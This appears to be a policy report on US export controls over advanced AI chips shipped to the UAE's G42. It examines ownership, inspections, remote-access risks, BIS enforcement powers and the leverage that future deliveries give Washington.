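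Purchases by UAE government agencies do not count toward the split between G42 and the American companies, so a ministry could import 50,000 chips without changing the ratio.

It is not even clear that the approvals of 2025 followed the split. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. On that basis, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 that November would account for about $2.7 billion, including their part of the buildings. For G42 to have had only a fifth, approvals for American companies would have had to be worth four times as much:

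4 × $2.7 billion ≈ $11 billion

NDTV described the American licences of October 2025 as worth several billion dollars. The threshold would be lower if the buildings were excluded, and about twice as high if the 35,000 chips were modules with two chip packages each. G42's share of the early approvals could therefore have been close to a fifth or well above it. The leaked terms do not require the ratio to hold in any given month, and later American purchases may have restored it.

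A fixed limit on the computing power that G42 and the Emirati government can run themselves would do more for security than a limit on their share of the chips, because the fixed limit would not rise as Microsoft bought more chips. BIS has used this kind of limit before, in the January 2025 rule.

### What American ownership of G42 would change

G42 may be able to keep buying chips without a licence after April 2027 by becoming an American company. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. Whether a sale to a US buyer would reduce that risk depends on which decisions the buyer could make.

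If BIS gave an American-owned G42 the same terms as the eight American companies on the approved list, G42 would no longer face a deadline, and its chips would count toward the American share. An 80/20 split would become 100/0 on paper, even if the servers, staff and customers stayed the same.

A buyer with voting control could replace the board and the chief executive, inspect the customer records and put its own people in charge of Core42's cloud. If the buyer were Microsoft, it could run Core42's machines under the security rules it uses elsewhere, and Core42's parent company would be directly subject to US law. This would address much of the concern about remote customers, the part of the problem an operator can control.

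A group of investment funds would probably do less to keep control with US companies, since funds rarely have staff who can run a cloud. TNW concluded that the existing American investments in G42, from Microsoft and Silver Lake, had not been enough for Washington. Raising the American stake from a minority to 51% would not help much if Emirati shareholders kept a veto over appointments or security.

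The new US company that G42 has considered setting up could own the chips and pay G42's existing staff to run them in Khazna's buildings. That might satisfy BIS, but the same staff would still hold the passwords and keys.

The effect of a sale would depend largely on whether it included Khazna. If Khazna stayed in Emirati hands, the chips would have the same host, whoever owned them. If the buyer also got Khazna, an American parent would own the buildings and employ the guards. The land, electricity grid and police would still be Emirati, as would the courts that settled any dispute over who could enter.

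The UAE may not want to sell a majority stake. G42's chairman is the president's brother, and Oracle's chairman expects Stargate UAE to serve every Emirati government agency. The government calls its computing sovereign, so it is unlikely to let a foreign owner shut it down at will. TNW expected a majority sale to face scrutiny in both Washington and Abu Dhabi.

American owners would also have a financial interest in G42 getting more chips. Just Security argued that the July rule would increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy, and a large US company with billions of dollars invested in G42 would be a persuasive ally in Washington. It could lose those billions if BIS stopped deliveries, so it would have equally good reasons to keep barred customers out and to lobby against a cutoff if one got in.

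## What a compliance check can and cannot detect

Whether G42 stays Emirati or finds an American buyer, US officials will need evidence of where its chips are and who is using them. In an inspection, an official visits the building for a day or so. The other checks rely mostly on data that the company running the chips collects about itself.

| Check | What it measures | Who holds the data | What escapes it |
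|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are present and in their declared use | BIS | Remote customers, and anything that changes after the visit |
| Company reports | Chips and customers, as the company lists them | The company, then BIS | Whatever the company omits or does not know |
| Customer screening | Who owns and controls each customer | The cloud operator | Front companies, and customers who resell their access |
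| Usage monitoring | Which accounts use the chips, when and how heavily | The cloud operator | A barred customer whose work looks ordinary |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Whoever runs the verification system | Remote use of chips that stay where they should be |

### How BIS inspects a buyer

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. Officials carry out a pre-licence check before anything ships to establish that the buyer is genuine. After delivery, they can do a post-shipment verification to confirm that the buyer still has the goods and uses them as declared.

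The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a review of controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how a check works. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy, visits the site and recommends a rating. A supervisor makes the final decision.

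The rating is favorable if the buyer is complying and unfavorable if there are signs of misuse or diversion. If the officer can't complete the check, perhaps because the company restricts access, the rating is "unverified". Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 were rated favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so unverified ratings were more than twice as common as unfavorable ones. A check on G42 could also end up unverified if the company let an officer count the chips but refused to open its customer files.

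Advance notice of a visit helps an operator hide some violations more than others. G42 could not easily bring racks of servers back from abroad in a few days, but an operator could suspend a customer's account before the visit and restore it afterward.

BIS selects unlicensed exports for checks as well as licensed ones, so the July 2026 rule does not by itself stop an officer from visiting G42. But the officer may have less to enforce, because BIS can make admitting inspectors a condition of a licence, and the rule contains no such condition. Just Security argued that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

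### How many inspectors BIS has

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers did about 1,620 of the checks (88%). Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 such officers overseas that June. If that number held all year, each officer completed about 135 checks, or two to three a week, on top of travel and paperwork. At that pace, an officer would have little time to study the access logs of a large data center.

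The bureau has grown since. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told lawmakers that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and 299 enforcement positions in total. He called these resources "spread too thin" and asked for money to expand to 65 officials overseas and 669 positions in total. He also asked for 38 more positions in the licensing unit, partly for engineers and technical experts who could support enforcement. An agency head asking for a bigger budget has a reason to stress the shortage, but the workload figures support his claim.

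BIS said in the Federal Register that it keeps an export control officer "presence" in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion. It did not say how many officers work there, and it does not appear to have published the results of any visit to a G42 data center.

Adding officers would not solve every problem with these checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 through 2024. Auditors found 99 still open in the bureau's case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, mostly because nobody had rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. The bureau's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors and have since agreed to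 monitor the checks more closely.

Delays like these would be serious for a staged release. G42's licence-free access lasts 270 days, so BIS would decide whether to renew that access before a year-long check had finished.

The same 642 checks covered about one in every 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong. This ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are harmless and BIS tries to pick the risky ones, but it does so unevenly. Most of the specialists interviewed for the Russia audit did not know or use the bureau's main targeting guide. One searched transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. This matters less for G42, because anyone searching for risky shipments to the UAE would notice 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, so slow follow-up is the more likely problem there.

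The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024 and no long-term plan for how many people it needs. The Gulf campuses will need inspections for many years, so yearly staffing estimates are a poor way to prepare.

### Counting 35,000 chips

Random sampling lets a small team check a large inventory. Suppose that 1% of the 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November 2025 are missing, or 350 chips. An officer draws serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip. Each draw has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

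100 chips: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

300 chips: 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The size of the inventory hardly matters. A sample of 300 would be almost as likely to detect a theft at a site with 500,000 chips if 1% of those were missing. Smaller thefts are much harder to detect. If only 35 of the 35,000 chips were gone, a sample of 300 would detect the theft about 26% of the time, and the officer would have to check nearly 2,900 chips for a 95% chance of detecting it.

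The officer also has to sample individual chips rather than whole racks. A GB300 server rack holds 72 chips, so 350 missing chips would fill about five of the site's roughly 486 racks. Anyone walking through could see five empty spaces, but a careful thief might fill them with dummy equipment. If the officer saved time by checking four whole racks, they would examine 288 chips but have only about a 4% chance of picking a dummy rack.

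The list of serial numbers from which officials draw the sample matters as much as the sample itself. If G42 supplies the list, the sample can't include a chip that the company never recorded. Nvidia's shipping records would be a better starting point, but officials would also need records of later sales inside the UAE, such as any from Oracle to G42.

### Checking location from a distance

Location verification could show, without a site visit, whether chips have left the country. In one method, a server at a known site sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. This is harder to cheat than asking the chip to report its own position.

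Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the message took at most 5 in each direction:

5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers

The time a chip takes to answer the server limits how far away it can be. A fast enough answer rules out China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. To fool the server, the smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key onto a device that stayed in Abu Dhabi.

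The method is too coarse to show whether a chip is in the right hall or in a warehouse across the city. It also can't distinguish a stolen chip from one that has failed or lost power, because neither responds. When a chip doesn't respond, officials would have to visit the site or check a repair record. If the campus becomes a network of sites, they would also need to know which moves G42 had reported in advance.

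G42 has promised to verify the location and physical control of its regulated hardware, but it has not explained how. If it operates the verification server itself, officials would be relying on its word for the result. They could avoid this by running the server themselves or giving the job to an independent company.

### When the chips stay and the customer is barred

Counting chips and checking their locations does not detect remote use. A barred Chinese laboratory could set up a software company in Dubai that rents 1,000 of G42's 35,000 chips. An inspection would not catch the laboratory, whether an officer checked 300 chips or all 35,000, because every chip would be in its place.

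The operator's records could expose the arrangement. Ownership documents might lead to the laboratory, and bank records would show who pays the bills. Login records would show where the engineers connect from, unless they connect through a server in another country. Transfer logs would show where the data came from and where the finished models went. None of these records would prove much alone, but together they could show a Dubai company taking its money from one Chinese address and sending its models to another, which would be much harder to explain.

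Random sampling works badly on customers. If G42 had 400 of them and one was a front, examining 100 at random would find it only a quarter of the time. Officials could do better by starting with the largest. BIS's November 2026 rule applies above the equivalent of about 758 H100s, and the whole tranche equals about 115,000:

115,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 152

At that rate, no more than about 150 customers could be over the threshold at once, few enough for officials to examine every one. An obvious way for the laboratory to stay under the threshold would be to rent through several small companies. Reviewers would then need the records for all customers so they could compare accounts for shared owners, payments or staff.

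Customer screening is supposed to catch front companies at the start. After BIS issued new guidance in May 2026, an article on Mondaq advised companies to identify a buyer's parent company and headquarters before shipping advanced chips. A cloud operator has to repeat this check, because new customers arrive and existing ones change owners long after the last shipment. Screening also misses legitimate customers who resell access, unless the operator can see who the final user is.

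Usage monitoring might detect what screening misses. In October 2025, Semafor reported that G42's data centers track activity in real time, including changes in computing levels that could indicate a customer is training a very large AI model. But a barred customer could run an already trained model instead, or split its work into many ordinary-looking jobs. Heavy computing use, which the monitoring does show, is also lawful for most customers.

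Officials depend on the operator to report who uses the chips. They can compare G42's chip inventory with Nvidia's shipping records, but no outside party has a list of G42's customers to compare with the one the company reports. Exporters' records show what Nvidia or a server maker sent and to whom, but not who later logged in. To check the customer list, an auditor would need access to G42's billing and login systems.

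### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs regulated American chips under a set of rules and technical controls that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, or RTE. G42 says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. According to the company, the RTE includes physical and login controls, staff screening, continuous logging, and the separation of regulated systems from others.

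Semafor reports that G42 keeps the computing equipment physically separate from systems such as cooling and security cameras, so that a hacker who broke into a camera would have a harder time reaching the servers. Semafor also reports that G42 buys hardware for these sites only from Western countries, screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there.

These measures address theft and hacking more directly than they address a front company whose application looks clean. The description of them also comes from G42 itself. The company says its controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, but that is a looser claim than passing an outside audit, which the January 2025 rule would have required.

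When the Commerce Department approved G42's chips in November 2025, the company described the RTE as "approved under" department and BIS guidelines (G42, 2025). The wording leaves open whether a US official reviewed the system or G42 judged that it met the guidelines. The State Department provided better confirmation in April 2026, when it described the RTE as "already operational" in a statement reported by Bloomberg Government. That statement confirms that the system exists and that officials were satisfied with G42's progress, but it does not give test results.

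In May 2025, Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party validations and active oversight by both governments. A year later, he again cited that oversight and called the arrangement "rigorous and transparent". No audit or validation appears in the public record. If auditors have done the work, G42 could publish a summary without revealing the layout of its buildings. It would have good reason to, since Kamlager-Dove and Meeks wrote after the July rule that significant concerns remained about its safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove.

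### The common operating picture

The common operating picture is meant to give US officials a view of G42's clusters between inspections. G42 announced in February 2026 that it intended to build the system, which would show where regulated chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 also planned to track the clusters' work cryptographically.

Jacob Helberg of the State Department praised the plan at a House hearing the next day. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quoted him as calling it a pilot for "a potential model on a voluntary basis". Helberg testified that the system "could allow" American policymakers to have "total transparency" about improper access to clusters that G42 uses and owns. G42 had agreed to build the system, but officials were not yet using it.

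Public accounts of the common operating picture's progress differ somewhat. In November 2025, G42 had already referred to one "developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration", though it may have meant a shared understanding between the governments rather than a monitoring system. In April 2026, two months after Helberg's testimony, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" such a system. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a web page updated after the July rule, describes G42 as "piloting" it. The safest reading is that a trial version was running by the summer of 2026 but no complete system had been announced.

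It is less clear what American officials see. The embassy claims that the pilot gives "US partners" a real-time, verifiable view of the chips, but those partners could be companies such as Microsoft rather than BIS. No US official has publicly described receiving data from it. Nobody has published an independent test of the system either, so outsiders can't judge whether it would detect a barred customer.

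Its coverage is also uncertain. Helberg spoke of clusters "used and owned by G42", which would exclude chips that the Emirati armed forces import for themselves. The phrase may or may not cover Stargate UAE, where G42 probably owns the chips but OpenAI uses them.

In the promise to track every "token", the word means a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes. Counting tokens would show how much work a customer's models do, but not who the customer is. Reading the text itself would alarm many lawful customers, including Emirati government agencies. G42 has not published what its system records about each token.

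Cryptography can make log records hard to alter. In one common design, the system signs each entry and includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone deletes or changes an entry, the codes no longer match. But the method protects only what the system recorded. If a front company gave a false name when it opened its account, the log would preserve the false name. A machine disconnected from the logging system would leave no entries, so officials would need to compare the log with an independent count of the chips.

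Another weakness of the common operating picture is that it is voluntary. The July rule does not mention it, and no published document requires G42 to keep it running or to give officials the original data instead of a summary. A private agreement might require this, but without one, G42 could cut off officials' access when it had the most reason to do so.

### Passing a check and being secure

A company passes a check if inspectors find no more faults than the rules allow in what they examine. It is secure if barred users can't reach the chips by any route, including routes the inspectors didn't examine. G42 could account for every chip in a count while renting chips to the Dubai company. It could also be secure and still fail a count, for example if it returned several broken chips to Nvidia without updating its inventory.

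BIS's voluntary Data Center Validated End-User program is already a model for setting conditions in advance. According to CSET, it authorizes exports to preapproved operators under strict compliance measures. A published standard for passing a check in the UAE would first have to define which G42 affiliates and sites it covers, whether it includes the building's host, and whether one "chip" means a package or a module with two packages.

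A compliance standard would need to tolerate some errors. If a single unexplained gap in a sample of 300 meant failure, a company with 35 harmless mistakes in its inventory would fail about a quarter of the time. The standard could give the company a few days to explain each gap with a repair or transfer record, and count only the gaps that remain unexplained.

The rules on customers would need at least as much detail. They would have to state how far up a customer's chain of ownership an operator must look, how often it must repeat the check, and whether customers may resell access. They would also have to list the billing, login and transfer records that operators must keep, and let someone other than G42 examine the originals. The assessor should also try to get past the controls, perhaps by opening an account through a front company to see whether the operator detects it.

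If a result is supposed to inform the next delivery, the standard also needs to give BIS a deadline for completing the check and limit how much notice the company gets. It would also have to specify how a rating of "unverified" counts, because if it counted as a pass, a company with something to hide would do best to obstruct the inspector.

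## What a failed check would trigger

No known public document sets an automatic consequence for a failed check on the Gulf deliveries. If an officer found racks missing in Abu Dhabi, BIS would have to choose a response from its general powers over exports, which range from a slower decision on the next licence to an order cutting a company off from American technology. G42 or Humain may have privately agreed to fixed penalties.

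### BIS's powers

Most of the powers in the table come from two parts of the export regulations. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* covers licences, and its *Enforcement and Protective Measures* covers violations and penalties. Two public lists of foreign parties have their own rules. The Unverified List names parties that BIS cannot vouch for, and the Entity List names parties it considers a risk.

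| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or deny the next licence | Doubts about a party or the intended use | BIS; the Defense, Energy and State departments can object | 90 days, not counting pauses | No chips under that application |
| Suspend or revoke a licence | No violation needed | BIS | Immediate, without notice | Stops chips not yet delivered |
| Change a licence's conditions | No violation needed | BIS | Immediate, without notice | Stricter terms for remaining deliveries |
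| Tell exporters they need a licence for a buyer | Specific facts suggesting a threat to US interests | A senior BIS official | Spoken notice, then a letter within two working days | Restores licensing for that buyer |
| Unverified List | BIS cannot complete a check for reasons outside US control | BIS | No published deadline | No licence exceptions; a signed statement before licence-free shipments |
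| Entity List | Specific facts suggesting a threat to US interests, such as obstructing a check | A committee of several departments | Vote within 30 days of a proposal | Licence needed for the items in the entry |
| Temporary denial order | An imminent violation | An assistant secretary of commerce | No prior hearing for the other side | Can bar a company from US-controlled goods |
| Longer denial order | A violation or certain criminal convictions | BIS | After a case or conviction | Can bar a company from US-controlled goods |
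| Civil penalty | A violation | BIS | No published deadline | A fine for each violation |
| Criminal penalty | A willful violation | A US court | After a conviction | Fine of up to $1 million; up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

BIS has 90 days to decide on a licence, but it can pause that period while it checks the buyer, seeks assurances from the buyer's government or negotiates new conditions with the applicant. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision. When BIS intends to refuse, it must give its reasons, and the applicant has 20 days to reply. The refusal becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS reverses its decision.

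BIS can revoke a licence much faster. According to its 2011 rule notice, *Export Administration Regulations*, it may revoke one to protect a foreign policy interest even if nobody has broken a rule.

The licence for an export from the United States belongs to the exporter, such as Nvidia or a server maker, even when people call it G42's. The exporter is responsible for the licence's conditions, except those directed at another party, and must tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to the buyer. An American company could therefore lose its licence because of a reporting failure in Abu Dhabi.

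### How BIS has responded to failed checks

BIS has repeatedly added parties to its Unverified List when its officers could not complete a check. One round added 33 parties in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *exports restricted to 33 chinese entities now on unverified list*. Another included four parties in the UAE, according to FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*.

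BIS can list a company without evidence of smuggling. *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, allows BIS to list a company that cannot show an officer what happened to its goods, that the officer cannot find, or whose government blocks the visit. BIS takes the company off the list after completing a satisfactory check, which gives the company a good reason to let the inspector in.

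A company that obstructs a check can be added to the harsher Entity List. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* lists refusing a check, stalling and providing misleading information as grounds for adding a company. If the host government prevents the check, officials usually start with the Unverified List. The website FinIntegrity described a policy of moving a company to the Entity List after 60 days if its government prevents an inspection.

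That policy, if still in force, is the closest thing to an automatic consequence. The regulation itself has no 60-day deadline and leaves the decision to officials. To apply it, they would also have to distinguish a company's refusal from its government's, which could be difficult with G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

BIS has also acted against parties in the UAE without waiting for an inspection. In a case published in February 2025, its enforcement office sought a 180-day temporary denial order against a group with addresses in Turkey, Serbia and Dubai (BIS, 2025). An assistant secretary can issue such an order without first hearing from its targets, according to the eCFR.

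### Individual licences and the July list

BIS could respond to a problem at Humain by delaying the company's next licence, but it doesn't have that option for G42 and the other companies on the July 2026 list.

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, which contains the list, explains how to add a company but not how to remove one. eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, the official summary of what BIS can do to prevent violations, does not mention removal either. Two of its four measures are suspending licences and suspending licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for certain exports. Neither would stop chip shipments to G42, because those shipments do not use a licence or an exception.

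BIS can still remove G42 by amending the regulation, and the amendment could take effect as quickly as the July rule did. That rule took effect immediately and without public comment because, as BIS explained in the Federal Register, export rules are exempt from the usual waiting period. The rule requires the secretary of commerce to consult others before an addition, but no published text states whether a removal would also require consultation.

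BIS has been clearer about who runs its older licence-free program for validated end users. According to BIS (2025), the interagency End-User Review Committee administers it under published rules.

The quickest way for BIS to stop deliveries without amending the list would be to notify exporters. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that part 744's end-use and end-user restrictions still apply to listed companies. Under part 744, a senior official could tell Nvidia and the main server makers that they now need a licence to supply G42, and BIS could again withhold the next licence.

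The official would need "specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable cause to believe that G42 was involved in activities against US interests, or posed a significant risk of becoming involved. Missing servers would probably meet this standard, but a few inventory errors probably would not.

Being put on the Unverified List would affect G42 less. It would lose its licence exceptions, but it does not need them for chips while it remains on the approved-entity list. Before each licence-free shipment, the exporter would need a signed statement from G42 agreeing to checks on any US-controlled goods from its transactions of the past five years. The July rule requires no such agreement, so putting G42 on the Unverified List would give BIS a written commitment to inspections without stopping deliveries.

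The Pentagon would have a formal say in putting a company on the Entity List, which it lacks when BIS approves companies for licence-free chips. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives votes to the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. Any of them can propose a company, and a majority can add it. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, so a single department could keep G42 on the list unless a higher body or the president overruled it.

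For now, BIS would also have to name each G42 company it wanted to restrict. A rule extending Entity List restrictions to businesses at least half owned by a listed company is on hold until January 10, 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Until then, an entry naming only Group 42 Holding might not cover Core42 or Khazna.

In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that it might also downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. Downgrading the UAE would affect many other goods before it affected G42's chips. The July rule exempts companies on the approved-entity list separately from the country's status, so moving the UAE back to its old country group would not by itself require G42 to get licences.

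BIS could also let G42's approval lapse in April 2027. It would not have to make a finding of fault, but G42 could keep importing chips until then.

### Conditions the July rule may have ended

G42 appears to no longer have to follow the reporting conditions attached to its November 2025 chips. Under the licensing regulations, when goods that once needed a licence become exportable without one, the exporter and the foreign buyer "are no longer bound" by the licence's conditions.

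Read literally, this released G42 in July 2026 from those reporting duties and any other conditions found only in the licence. It would also have released Microsoft and Oracle from any licence conditions against selling their Emirati servers to another listed company. A separate agreement could keep the duties in force, and companies remain liable for violations before July.

The regulation does not cover what happens if the exemption later ends. G42's approval could lapse in April without restoring the old conditions on chips the company already has. BIS would then need to attach new reporting duties to a later licence or rely on whatever G42 had promised privately.

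### Chips that are already installed

BIS can stop a shipment at any stage. If the chips are already on a ship, it can order their return or have them unloaded at a port along the way. Once G42 has the chips running in Abu Dhabi, revoking the licence affects only later deliveries.

The installed chips are still subject to US export rules. G42 cannot sell them without a licence to an Emirati company that is not on the approved-entity list, even if the chips stay in the country. It would also need a licence under the November rule to move them to Malaysia. If G42 lost its own place on the list, it could keep using its own lawfully acquired servers but would need a licence to buy more from Oracle's Emirati operation.

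The rules are much stricter for chips involved in a violation. No one who knows of the violation may buy, sell, store, transport, finance, use or service those chips. Nvidia could not knowingly repair a stolen server, and a bank could not knowingly lend against it. These restrictions would make the server harder to maintain and resell but would not switch it off.

If an exporter obtained a licence by misrepresenting or concealing a material fact, the licence counts as void from the day BIS issued it. Every chip shipped under it would then have been exported without permission, including chips that G42 had installed and used properly. Nvidia and other suppliers that learned of the deception would have to stop servicing the chips.

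Combining penalties could also limit repairs. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* refers to a standing exception for replacement parts, which might let G42 keep its older servers running after it left the approved-entity list. The same regulation bars companies on the Unverified List from using exceptions, so placing G42 on that list as well would make the exception unavailable for parts that needed a licence.

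US law also allows the government to confiscate goods seized under the export rules. American officers could seize a server that came back to the United States for repair, but they would need Emirati cooperation to take one from a data center in Abu Dhabi.

### What Microsoft could do about a breach

The full text of the binding agreement behind Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 is not public, so outsiders cannot check what G42 would owe for a breach, who would settle a dispute, or whether the US or Emirati government could halt deliveries under the agreement.

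If Microsoft used its audit rights and found that G42 had violated the export regulations, the regulations would encourage Microsoft to report the violation but generally not require it to. The private agreement or a licence condition still in force might require a report. Even if Microsoft did not report the violation, it could not knowingly continue to service or finance the chips involved.

If Microsoft had taken part in the violation, it would have a stronger reason to report it. BIS reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations and counts it against them if they deliberately hide a significant one. To get the reduction, Microsoft would have to report the violation before officials had learned of it elsewhere and begun an inquiry. It would then normally have 180 days to submit a full account.

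### A late report

If Humain's licence contains a reporting condition and the company submits a chip inventory two months late, the delay is a violation even when every chip is in place. BIS could fine the company, demand more frequent reports or hold up the next licence while it asks questions.

An honest filing mistake would probably count as a minor violation. Companies can disclose several minor violations together in a short quarterly report. BIS can suspend a fine during a probation period and collect it if the company breaks the terms.

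The same delay by G42 might not break any export rule, because the July rule appears to have ended the reporting conditions in G42's licence. BIS could ask for the inventory, and a private agreement might require G42 to provide it. Otherwise, BIS's best chance to act on the delay would be the April renewal decision, when it could consider G42's record or ask for a new reporting commitment.

### Missing servers

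Suppose an officer finds that five server racks, holding 360 chips, are missing from a G42 site, and G42 cannot explain where they went. This fits one of the published grounds for adding G42 to the Unverified List, but the listing would not stop the next delivery. BIS could stop it by notifying the exporters individually that they needed licences. If officials had evidence that more racks were about to leave, they could seek a temporary denial order.

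G42 might have sold the racks to an Emirati company across the city. That sale would still have needed a licence if the buyer was not on the approved-entity list. Giving BIS a false explanation would be a separate violation. G42 also has a continuing duty to correct earlier statements to BIS, so it would have to correct an old inventory once it learned that it was wrong.

If the racks had reached China, BIS could punish G42 and any middlemen but would have little chance of recovering the chips. The Entity List committee could vote within a month to restrict G42's future purchases. A criminal case would take longer, since prosecutors would have to prove that someone acted willfully.

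### A barred customer using the chips remotely

Suppose a Chinese AI laboratory is renting 1,000 of G42's chips, the equivalent of at least 3,300 H100s, through a front company in Dubai. That is well above the November rule's threshold of about 758 H100s, so an exporter who knows of the arrangement needs a licence to send more chips to the data center that houses them.

The rule depends on what the exporter knows at the time of shipment, so a convincing front company could fool both G42 and Nvidia without putting Nvidia in breach. If BIS then told Nvidia what it had found, further shipments to the site would need a licence. BIS would not have to amend the approved-entity list, or restrict G42's other data centers unless they were linked to this one.

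Morrison Foerster explain that switching chips already at the site to a restricted use can require a licence, even if the company holding them took no part in the original export. G42 could therefore be in violation if it knowingly let the laboratory take over machines that Emirati customers had been using.

Even after G42 closed the account, the laboratory would keep any models it had already downloaded.

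At 3.3 H100s per chip, a customer renting fewer than about 230 of G42's chips would fall below the threshold. BIS would then need another ground, such as evidence of a restricted military use. The November rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, so a large Chinese online retailer could lawfully use thousands of the chips to suggest products to shoppers.

### A breach by an American company

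Suppose Oracle's Emirati subsidiary hands a row of servers to an unlisted local bank without the required licence. BIS could not put Oracle on the Entity List, because the regulation bars it from listing a US person. The Unverified List is also for foreign parties. A subsidiary incorporated in the UAE might not share its American parent's protection.

Oracle would still have more to lose than a foreign company in some respects. It would be easier to prosecute, and the Pentagon could suspend its right to bid for government contracts. BIS could fine Oracle or remove it from the approved-entity list, which would make it apply for licences in the UAE again.

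A standard denial order could cut Oracle off from US-controlled goods far beyond Abu Dhabi, disrupting customers who had no part in the breach. BIS can write a narrower order, perhaps covering only the Emirati subsidiary or one type of equipment. For up to two years, it can also make the company's export permissions conditional on paying a fine.

G42 could also suffer from an American operator's mistake. If OpenAI and Oracle rented enough of Stargate UAE's chips to a Chinese company, exporters who knew about it would need a licence to send more chips there, even if G42, the probable owner, had done nothing wrong.

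If G42 moved its chips into a new US company to keep its approval after April, BIS could no longer use the Entity List against the company holding them. It could still fine that company, deny its export privileges or remove it from the approved-entity list.

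## Whether Washington would withhold the next delivery

BIS could stop deliveries to G42 within days by telling exporters that they need a licence. That power deters G42 only if the company expects BIS to use it, and a cutoff would hurt American companies and an ally in the war with Iran.

### Leverage over a three-year schedule

The earlier condition for compliance, p × q × V > G, is easier to apply to a series of deliveries in a shorter form:

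c × F > G

Here c combines the chances of detection and cutoff, and F is the number of chips still to come. G, the gain from a breach, is also measured in chips.

Suppose G42 receives 100,000 chips a year for three years. This matches its share under the leaked terms, which Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025) reported, citing Bloomberg. Suppose also that a breach has a 50% chance of being detected and leading to a cutoff.

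| Point in the schedule | Installed chips | Chips still to come | Expected loss from a breach | Chance of cutoff needed to deter a breach worth 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first delivery | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | More than 20% |
| After the second delivery | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | More than 40% |
| After the third delivery | 300,000 | 0 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

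The gain from a breach probably grows over the same period, because a company with more chips can rent more of them to a barred customer. Washington's leverage would shrink as that gain grew. After the first delivery, G42 would risk losing one future chip for every chip it had installed, but after the second it would risk only one for every four.

Officials could slow this decline by making the later deliveries larger. If G42 received 50,000 chips, then 100,000, then 150,000, its expected loss would be 125,000 chips after the first delivery, 75,000 after the second, and still zero after the third.

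### What keeps the threat alive

If the agreement lasted until 2030, it would include six yearly deliveries instead of three. After the third, G42 would still expect 300,000 chips, and a breach would reduce that number by 150,000 on average. The extension only postpones the problem, since the expected loss would still reach zero after the sixth delivery.

A series with no planned end works better. If G42 always sees an 80% chance that another yearly delivery will follow the latest one, it expects four more on average (0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 400,000 chips, however many it already has. It would therefore always lose 200,000 chips by committing a breach.

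Obsolescence has a similar effect, because a company with aging chips will want new ones. Suppose each chip needs replacing after four years. When the three-year schedule ends, G42 would still want 300,000 replacements, arriving at 100,000 a year starting two years later. If it discounts a chip by 20% for each year of waiting, those replacements would be worth as much to it as about 156,000 chips delivered immediately. A 50% chance of losing them would be an expected loss of about 78,000 chips, even though the original series had ended.

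G42 also depends on American companies for software updates and spare parts, so a cutoff that included them would reduce the value of the chips it already had. If losing this support reduced their value by a fifth, a 50% chance of a cutoff would add the equivalent of 10,000 chips to the expected loss after the first delivery and 30,000 after the third. This is the only part of the threat that grows as the chips arrive, but its size depends on what the cutoff covers, and G42 could reduce it by stocking up on spare parts.

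All of these figures assume that G42 will get its chips if it behaves. Suppose instead that it sees a 20% chance of losing them anyway, perhaps because of a new law or a change of mind in Washington. After the first delivery, the extra loss from a breach would be

(0.5 − 0.2) × 200,000 = 60,000 chips

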